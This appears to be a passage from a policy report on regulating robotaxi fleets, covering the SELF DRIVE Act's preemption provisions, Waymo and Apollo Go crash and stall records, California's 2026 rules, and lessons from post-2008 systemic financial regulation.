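The bill does contain one limit on numbers. If NHTSA let a manufacturer carry paying passengers in test vehicles, it could cap the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue, and set different caps in different places. The cap is meant to stop "de facto deployment" of vehicles that don't meet federal standards. It would no longer apply once the vehicles met those standards, even if the streets were crowded.

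### What the states would keep

The preemption clause in H.R. 7390 concerns manufacture and sale. If a manufacturer has developed a safety case, no state or city could prohibit the manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling or importing the system or introducing it into interstate commerce. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes that the federal database covers, although states would have access to the data. They could still ask for reports on stoppages that caused no crash.

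As in the AV START Act, a document the company writes would remove part of a state's power. The bill would not give the state a right to see the document or require anyone at NHTSA to read it first.

The January draft listed no powers that the states would keep. The bill as introduced lists seven, including traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance and "congestion management". Three days later, Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee that handled the bill, proposed replacing the whole text in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026).

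| | Discussion draft, 5 January | Bill as introduced, 5 February | Bilirakis substitute, 8 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must support | The system meets the needs for vehicle safety | The system poses no unreasonable risk | The system meets the need for vehicle safety |
| Safety monitoring of cars in use | Optional part of the safety case | Absent | Optional part of the safety case |
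| Crash with a police report but no listed injury or damage | Manufacturer must report it | No duty to report it | Manufacturer must report it |
| State powers expressly kept | None listed | Seven, plus laws on sale and repair | Nine, including some authority over operation |

The introduced bill bars states from banning the sale of these vehicles but also preserves any state law "relating to the sale" of them by a manufacturer. The substitute would fix this awkward passage by having the exception cover laws on the relationship between manufacturers and dealers instead.

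The substitute's new exception for operation is narrower than it first appears. States would keep their authority over the operation of vehicles where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system. Almost any rule about driving would qualify when a human is driving. But when the system is driving, a rule on how to pass a parked fire engine is also a rule about the system's performance, so a manufacturer could argue that the exception doesn't protect it. The separate exception for traffic laws might still protect the rule.

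In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November would cap each robotaxi operator's fleet at 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). If H.R. 7390 became law, the city could defend the cap as congestion management. A robotaxi company could reply that because it runs its cars itself instead of selling them, a limit on how many it may run prohibits "in part" their introduction into commerce. The city seems to have the better argument, since H.R. 7390 expressly preserves congestion management, but its wording leaves room for a lawsuit.

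### Where the bills stand in December 2026

A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved H.R. 7390 by 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026, in the bill's first vote. The US Congress action record lists the vote as the step that forwarded the bill to the full committee, although Smart Cities Dive (2026) and Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, attributed the vote to the full committee. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that the other eleven bills on that day's agenda passed by voice vote.

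Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had worked on the bill with Latta but withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. She objected to the current draft, but Smart Cities Dive reported that she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually.

By June the SELF DRIVE Act had gone no further, while the full committee had approved a companion bill on general vehicle safety by 48 to 1, according to Congress Docket. The companion bill had no major provisions on automated vehicles. The committee's leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the surface transportation bill, which Congress passes every few years to fund roads and public transport.

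The package already had its own rules for automated trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe the BUILD America 250 Act in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite the article's title, only the House transportation committee had approved the bill, by 62 to 2 in May. The bill would require a safety case showing that an automated truck or bus performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. This benchmark is clearer than "no unreasonable risk", though comparing automated and human-driven vehicles would still need good data.

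The truck framework also covers decisions that H.R. 7390 does not. Remote drivers would need proper licences, and their time monitoring a vehicle would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A committee of companies, unions, police, safety groups and others would recommend how many vehicles one remote worker may be responsible for. Federal law can do this for trucks because a separate agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, already regulates how interstate trucking firms operate. The federal government has an agency that regulates cars as products, but none that regulates their operators.

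The full House never voted on the BUILD America 250 Act. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) counted fewer than 20 working days between the November elections and the new Congress and thought a vote unlikely. Davis works for Transportation for America, which wants the bill dropped. In *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, Obando (2026) describes an extension that keeps existing programmes running until 11 December.

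*Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee from January, has said he will not start from scratch. The truck framework therefore has a fair chance of returning in 2027. The prospects for H.R. 7390 look worse, because the subcommittee split along party lines and the party that opposed the bill is about to control the House. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

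NHTSA doesn't need a new law to act. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to a series of mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This could shift more power from the states to the federal government than H.R. 7390 would. Under the existing preemption clause, a federal standard for some aspect of driving behaviour would displace any state standard for the same behaviour that wasn't identical, without the bill's list of preserved state powers to limit the effect. Such a standard is still some way off, since the agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments first.

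Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would create standard procedures for companies whose vehicles encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). Like the other bills, it is not law and faces the same January deadline.

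### A national market or local streets

Supporters of a single national rule can point out that a car's design cannot change at a state line. A truck driving from Texas to California would be subject to several sets of rules, and if they conflicted, no single design could satisfy them all. The industry also wants rules that last. Even Congresswoman Dingell, who voted against the bill, complained in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that administrations had treated the car industry "like a ping-pong ball".

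Expertise is another reason to act nationally. Judging whether sensors can recognise a child in the rain takes engineers, test tracks and data that few cities could afford. Software faults also tend to be national, since a company may run the same version everywhere. If a robotaxi in Phoenix misreads a school bus, one with the same software in Austin will probably do so too, and an agency with crash data from both cities can notice the pattern sooner than either city could. Supporters add that delay means more deaths. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported Bilirakis's argument that automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error. The strength of that argument depends on how the vehicles compare with human drivers, which a count of human errors cannot establish.

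Opponents of the bill argue that city officials know which roads ambulances use, when schools close and where Saturday's parade will be, and can close a street the same day, while a federal agency could hardly make a rule for that parade within a year. Safety groups object on different grounds. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, called the bill's assertion of federal authority "broad and unnecessary". The National Governors Association also raised concerns about the loss of state authority, according to Legis1, and unions opposed the bill.

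The industry's growth also weakens the case for passing a federal law urgently. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that companies have expanded to more places without one, so the patchwork of state rules has not been "entirely prohibitive". On the other hand, local governments can use their power for purposes that have little to do with traffic. The proposal in Washington, DC, would combine the introduction of robotaxis with a right for rideshare drivers to organise. That may be good labour policy, but a company could fairly say that it has nothing to do with whether its cars drive safely.

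Much of this disagreement disappears when decisions about the vehicle are separated from decisions about traffic. It would be wasteful for fifty states to test the same sensors, and odd for NHTSA to decide how many taxis may wait outside a stadium. Rules about how the software should behave at a particular place and time are harder to assign, because they require knowledge of both the vehicle and local conditions. At an emergency scene, for example, a fire chief has to decide where vehicles may go, but the vehicles must be able to process the order. A national interface rule could specify how any robotaxi receives and follows such an order, and leave the order itself to the fire chief. San Francisco's leaders have good reason to guard local authority, but they supported Mullin's national bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*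 (2026). This division of responsibility may explain their support.

### The British approach

In Britain, by contrast, Parliament can legislate for both the vehicle and the traffic. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, manufacturers cannot certify their own vehicles as self-driving and need government authorisation. The safety principles behind that authorisation must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

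The Act also makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The entity must make sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts. The government can demand information, impose fines and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Under H.R. 7390, by contrast, the safety case comes before the sale, and even the Bilirakis substitute makes a description of later safety monitoring optional. American regulators could still use recalls and investigations, but only after they had found a problem.

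For journeys without a responsible human in the vehicle, the Act provides for licensed operators, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. This rule applies to companies, and it lets the government regulate remote staff and other parts of a fleet's operation that fall outside the American definition of driving. A taxi-like service that runs under one of the Act's passenger permits also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, and the government must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect.

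An operator's licence does not by itself prevent congestion, especially when several licensed companies send their cars to the same place. There is also little experience by which to judge the British licensing scheme, since the government planned to put the full scheme into effect only in the second half of 2027.

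## What have robotaxi fleets shown?

Robotaxis have been on public streets long enough to compare the safety record of individual cars with the behaviour of the fleet. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, with nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they have twice jammed traffic in San Francisco. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, about 100 cars from Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the same evening.

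### Crashes per mile

The main independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

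Deciding which crashes to count was the hard part, because companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, such as a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and kept a crash only if a reasonable person might have reported it. Of 736 crashes from all companies, 22% met this standard. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because its rivals publish little or nothing about their mileage.

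The result varies by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars did not yet drive without a human. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, so San Francisco's includes Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city.

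In its own newer figures, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77, and its rate of crashes with serious injuries is 95% below the benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over the first 56.7 million miles.

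The human crash rate used as a benchmark depends heavily on how it is calculated. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its San Francisco figure is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. But they also applied a stricter test to Waymo's crashes, so they too found about four-fifths fewer injury crashes overall.

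Some of that reduction comes from having fewer people in the cars to hurt, rather than from driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit, though Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it.

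Jang also found that robotaxis were often stationary when a crash happened. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the robotaxis were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. Stopping when in doubt probably helps keep a single car's crash rate low, but that rate does not include the time lost by people stuck behind the car.

### A queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In unclear cases, it sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

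Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state utilities commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

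At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, which summarised a hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which is consistent with the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

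Some of the most useful numbers are still missing. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had also withheld the number of stops when regulators asked for it in early January. Waymo released that number three weeks later.

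Suppose, using invented numbers to show how such a delay builds up, that remote staff can clear 80 requests a minute and the cars send 120. The backlog grows by 40 a minute, so after 30 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting. A car that requests help at that point waits 1,200/80 = 15 minutes, even though every car follows its rules and the staff work at full speed. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

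With half as many cars, only 60 requests would arrive each minute and the staff would keep up. A single car tested on a quiet day would get a prompt answer whatever the size of the fleet. A real queue would grow less steadily, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. Waymo's 829 cars, for example, could not have had 1,200 waiting at once. But a waiting car can also block others, which may then need help too.

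In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from the power cut showed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may have to free one car before another can move, which Smith thought would be difficult under an approach that "treats each AV as independent rather than as part of a broader system". Suppose ten cars stand in a line and the front car sends its request for help last. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they will clear the other nine cars to proceed first, though none of them can move until the front car does.

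Smith was speculating, since Waymo had not yet explained the stoppages. The company has since confirmed that it had a backlog, but it has not confirmed that the order of its answers made the stoppages worse. The president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, Sam Gebler, has described similar chain reactions, in which one confused car at the head of a line turns the rest into "paperweights".

### A hundred cars at once

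Less is known about the Wuhan incident. On 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. Media reports put the number of cars involved at about 100.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Lu called customer service repeatedly but got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stalled cars.

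Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that the fault was probably in the link between the cars and Baidu's backend, not in the driving software. If so, the Wuhan incident was a common-cause failure, in which each car may have reacted correctly to losing contact. More staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they could not have helped cars that had lost contact with them.

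### Fireworks and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic afterwards and several ran out of battery. Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. It said some cars drove off once traffic cleared, crews towed those that had run out of battery while idling, and nobody was hurt.

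Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars were struggling before the fireworks began, and that by the end of the show they stood in travel lanes and had trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). KQED also reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours.

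Robotaxis were only part of the traffic in that jam. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) points out that more people came than the city expected, many of them in their own cars. The city's transport agency apologised for the evening. A letter from Uber singled out obstructions by Waymo's cars, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the delay the robotaxis caused.

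The flat batteries show how a jam can prolong itself. An idling robotaxi still powers its sensors and computers, so a long wait drains the battery, and a car that can't move makes everyone else wait longer. The company could reduce the risk by sending fewer cars to the waterfront, or only those with plenty of charge.

At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that weekend. That looks like a plain product fault, because engineers could reproduce it with a single car on a test track.

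### Could better software have prevented the jams?

Waymo told the utilities commission that the December stoppages did not call for new rules. It had already added an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. It could also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there would ask for confirmation less often. The confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, and it was adapting them to a larger fleet.

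The arithmetic in the queue example supports Waymo, because if the cars sent requests half as often, the total would fall from 120 to 60 a minute and no backlog would form. Fixing the Wuhan failure might have taken only a backup link, or cars that pull over to the roadside when the link fails, which Zhu said they should ideally be able to do. In each of the three cases, one company controlled the cars, the software, the remote staff and the dispatch, so it didn't need a rival's permission to fix the problem.

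Smith also makes a product-level argument. A car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3, not Level 4, because it relies on someone else to get it out of trouble. Companies also cannot easily excuse these failures as freak events. A federal regulator wrote in a July 2026 letter, quoted by Entrepreneur, that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

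This reading fits December and Wuhan well, as far as anyone can tell without Baidu's explanation. These were mainly company faults that a company could repair, but it would have to test its cars, staff and communications together under heavy load. A company-level rule could require that test, whereas a product rule would miss such faults.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution at dark junctions. The repair reduces these checks, so the cars block less traffic but may take more risks at the junction. Waymo can measure its own crashes, but it cannot easily measure how a delay affects an ambulance crew or the people waiting for it.

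On 4 July, six months after the power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets again for different reasons. Software flaws explain less of this failure than of the earlier one, because Waymo could not plan for unscheduled road closures and had no control over the private cars. Better dispatch would surely have helped, though, and one more failure doesn't prove that software can't solve the problem.

In December, too, Waymo lacked information that the city had. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. More texts followed over the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The mayor was doing part of a system operator's job without the power to order Waymo to act.

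The three reconstructions are evidence about large groups of identical products under one owner, in traffic the owner doesn't control. None of them involves two companies' fleets jamming each other. With several large fleets in one city, a company could no longer fix every such problem by changing its own software.

### What California changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, before the July jam. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main provisions, which include every kind of rule in this field. Some of them take effect in stages.

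| Measure | What it requires or allows | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The company must show that its hardware, software and operations are safe | Product regulation, with a company-level part |
| Voice link | Emergency crews must be able to speak to the company through the car | Interface rule |
| 30-second hotline | The company must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | Company-level regulation |
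| Geofencing order | Local emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis, and companies must direct their cars out within two minutes | System regulation |
| Operating limits | The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions | System regulation, but for one company at a time |

The geofencing order lets local officials bar every company's robotaxis from an area during an emergency, an authority Lurie lacked in December. Such orders depend on a rule about the interface for receiving them. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure, so a car boxed in by traffic could still be in the area an hour later.

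The hotline addresses another failure from December, when Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to the city. But the 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency crews, so a car's own request for help could still wait 15 minutes, as in the queue example, without breaking the rule.

The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. This is the closest thing to a cap, but it does not set a standing limit on the number of robotaxis in a city.

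Such limits also lead to more injuries if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Moving a million miles from Waymo's cars back to human drivers would cause about three more injury crashes by Waymo's figures, or about one by those of Teoh and colleagues. A regulator would have to weigh those injuries against the harm from traffic jams, but researchers have counted crashes for years and hardly anyone has counted blockages. The new rules may help, since companies must report their mileage and the times when a vehicle becomes immobilised.

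The law firm Covington explains that the DMV will evaluate the safety cases itself, which the federal bill would not require NHTSA to do. Covington also warns that federal law might preempt some of the design requirements, including the voice link. The Teamsters union has promised to sue over the rules, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to undo them.

### A mayor's letter and a national freeze

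On 16 July 2026, Mayor Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for stricter standards, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." According to EVWire, companies would have to show that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes and reroute service in an emergency. They would also have to test their systems under unusually heavy traffic and share live data with local agencies. Most of these requirements are company-level regulation, but the data sharing would need an interface rule.

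Lurie had to ask because San Francisco's mayor has little authority to set standards for robotaxis, which the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulate. Six weeks after the fireworks, the commission's staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which covers a larger service area and a new vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The city's emergency officials can now close an area during an incident, but that power doesn't include deciding beforehand how many robotaxis may serve a fireworks show.

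China responded to the Wuhan failure by directly limiting the number of robotaxis. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that by late April 2026 the authorities had suspended new robotaxi licences, stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets and called for a review. This was a blunt form of system regulation because it also held back companies whose cars had worked normally. The freeze kept the number of cars exposed to another such failure from growing, but existing fleets could still fail in the same way because limiting their size does not repair a communication link.

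The freeze lasted a few months. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reports that authorisations were in force again by 23 July. The self-driving company Momenta received a test licence in Shenzhen that month, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026). In October the carmaker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, a last major test before full commercial service, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

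Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with lighter traffic. City officials had promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. By early September, the company had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

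## What did finance learn when it looked beyond the single bank?

Waymo could repair much of what went wrong in San Francisco because it owned every car in its fleet. Banks have different owners, but they lend to one another, hold many of the same assets and depend on the same markets for cash. For decades regulators tried to keep each bank sound and assumed that the system would then be sound too. The crisis of 2008 discredited that assumption, and regulators have since tried, with mixed success, to regulate the system as well.

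### Sound banks and a sound system

A bank runs mostly on borrowed money. Its equity, also called capital, is what would be left for the shareholders if it repaid everything it owed, and losses reduce equity first. Regulators therefore require a minimum ratio of equity to assets. This is a typical tool of microprudential policy, which is meant to keep each firm from failing, while macroprudential policy is meant to keep the whole financial system stable.

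Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives equal attention to every security, while a macroprudential supervisor looks at the performance of the whole portfolio. The macroprudential supervisor worries most about very large banks and banks that are likely to fail together.

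In a speech to bank supervisors, Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, questioned the maxim that the financial system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. He thought supervisors who followed it would try to do too much, because the occasional failure of a bank is harmless and protecting every bank weakens market discipline. They could also achieve too little, because they would overlook the effects of what banks do to stay sound. A bank that lends more cautiously in a recession protects itself, but if all banks do so, the recession gets worse and more of their existing borrowers default.

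Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, distinguishes microprudential policy, which takes risk as given, from macroprudential policy, which treats some of it as the result of banks' own reactions. A microprudential regulator sets requirements bank by bank, and the safety of the system is whatever results. A macroprudential regulator first decides how much loss the system can bear, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much that bank adds to the system's risk.

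### A prudent sale that ruins everyone

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its equity is 5, and the regulator requires equity of at least 5% of assets. The assets then lose 1 in value, which leaves assets of 99 and equity of 4, a ratio of about 4%. With equity of 4, the bank can hold assets of at most 80, so it sells 19 and repays debt with the proceeds.

If only one bank does this, other investors buy the assets and little else happens. But suppose every bank holds the same assets, suffers the same loss and sells 19 at once. For simplicity, assume they all get the full price for those 19 and the price then drops by 2%. The 80 that each bank kept is now worth 78.4, and the bank's equity has fallen to 2.4. That supports assets of only 48, so each bank must sell another 30.4, more than it sold the first time. If the price had dropped by 5%, every bank's equity would have been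 wiped out.

In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues argue that spirals of this kind were at the root of the 2008 crisis and nearly all earlier ones. They point out that highly regulated institutions were central to the crisis, so extending the same rules to more firms would not have been enough. In the example, an inspector would find every bank obeying the rule that forces them to sell.

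The bank could also restore its ratio without selling anything, by raising 0.95 of new equity and using it to repay debt. It would then have equity of 4.95 on assets of 99, which is 5%. Other banks would much prefer this, but investors are reluctant to put money into banks during a crisis. Lending also falls when banks shrink. New loans to large borrowers fell by 79% between mid-2007 and late 2008, according to research cited in *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024).

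A chain of loans can carry a risk that no single bank's accounts show. In an example that Brunnermeier and colleagues take from the economist Martin Hellwig, a customer deposits money that they can withdraw at any time. The first bank lends it to a second for one week, the second lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on. Each bank lends the money for only one week longer than it is sure to have it. But with 52 banks in the chain, the last loan runs for a year and still depends on the customer not withdrawing the deposit.

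Diversification can also mislead a supervisor who looks at one bank at a time. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of assets is safer than one that lends only to shipping companies. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they will take losses at the same time. Banks with different specialities would each be riskier but could be safer as a group.

Trouble can spread between banks because they owe each other money or simply because they are similar. In September 2008 the insurer AIG owed $10 billion to six financial firms, and officials feared that its failure would bring them down too. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that month, investors fled Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Neither was among Lehman's largest unsecured creditors, but both had similar businesses to Lehman's, and investors wondered which would fail next.

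### The tools built after 2008

The main American reform law (the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010) and an international agreement called Basel III introduced most of the tools in the table. Trading halts are older, but regulators extended them after 2010.

| Tool | What it requires | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for the largest banks | Extra equity of 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets | The damage one bank's failure would do to others |
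| Countercyclical buffer | Up to 2.5% more equity in booms, which regulators can release in a downturn | The cycle of boom and bust |
| Stress test | Enough equity to survive an imagined severe recession | Losses that hit many banks at once |
| Counterparty limit | In the US, one giant bank may have at most 15% of its core capital at risk with another | Chains of failures |
| Central clearing | Traders must settle standard derivatives through a clearing house | The web of debts between traders |
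| Trading halt | The exchange stops trading after a steep price move | Selling that feeds on itself |

The countercyclical buffer follows from an argument in Crockett's speech. Measured risk is usually lowest near the top of a boom, when asset prices are high and few borrowers default, yet this is when the danger is greatest. A rule tied to measured risk therefore requires the least capital just when banks should be building it up.

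Suppose the regulator had raised the requirement to 7% during the boom, so the bank in the fire-sale example had equity of 7 on assets of 100. After a loss of 1, it has 6 on 99, or about 6.1%. If the regulator now lowers the requirement to 5%, the bank doesn't have to sell anything. If the requirement stays at 7%, the bank has to sell about 13 of its assets, even though it is much stronger than the bank in the original example. The buffer prevents a fire sale only if banks are allowed to use it and believe they can do so safely.

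Central clearing simplifies the debts between banks. Suppose that bank A owes B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes A 10. If A stops paying, B may be unable to pay C. A clearing house stands between the parties, so each deals only with it. Here the three debts would cancel out. The clearing house also collects deposits against losses and spreads any remaining loss among its members. About 15% of swaps, a common type of derivative, went through clearing houses in 2007. By 2021, 78% of interest rate swaps and 62% of credit default swaps did, Kress and Zhang report. Some scholars worry that this merely concentrates the danger in the clearing house, which now must not fail.

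### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The two American market regulators reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

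The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

The disturbance had already spread to individual shares, where many firms' automated systems had stopped trading. Some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

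The fund's program did what the fund had instructed, and as far as the report shows, so did most of the programs it traded with. But a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market that day by placing orders he meant to cancel. Experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

Better product rules would have helped, since a selling program with a price limit would have stopped by itself. Later in 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. But a firm that tested the program in a calm market would have seen it sell steadily, because the loop occurred only when other firms' programs raised the volume.

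The market-wide trading halt that American stock exchanges adopted after the crash of 1987 did not trigger that day, because it required a fall of 10%. Regulators lowered the threshold to 7% and added separate pauses and price bands for individual shares. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt stopped trading on four days.

Halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a halt that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abandoned it. Investors who saw prices approaching the limit apparently rushed to sell while they still could. A pause has to be long enough for people to check what is happening, but not so long or predictable that they rush to sell before it starts.

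### Regulating dangerous firms or dangerous activities

Before 2008, no single American authority supervised the overall soundness of large insurers and investment banks. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the heads of the main financial regulators. The council can designate a firm other than a bank as systemically important, which puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. It can also recommend stricter rules for an activity, whichever firms engage in it.

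The council designated four such firms in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation. The council had described what would happen if MetLife got into serious trouble, but had not assessed how likely that was, even though its own guidance required it to. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

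This standard is hard for a regulator of rare disasters to meet. A firm that has never come close to failing leaves little evidence for estimating how likely it is to fail, and the reason for designating it is the damage its failure would do. But designation is expensive, and without some test of likelihood a council could designate almost any large firm by imagining a severe enough crisis.

The other three designations ended too. The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold much of its business and become less of a threat. Supporters can fairly count this as a success. The council then released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, leaving no designated firms of this kind.

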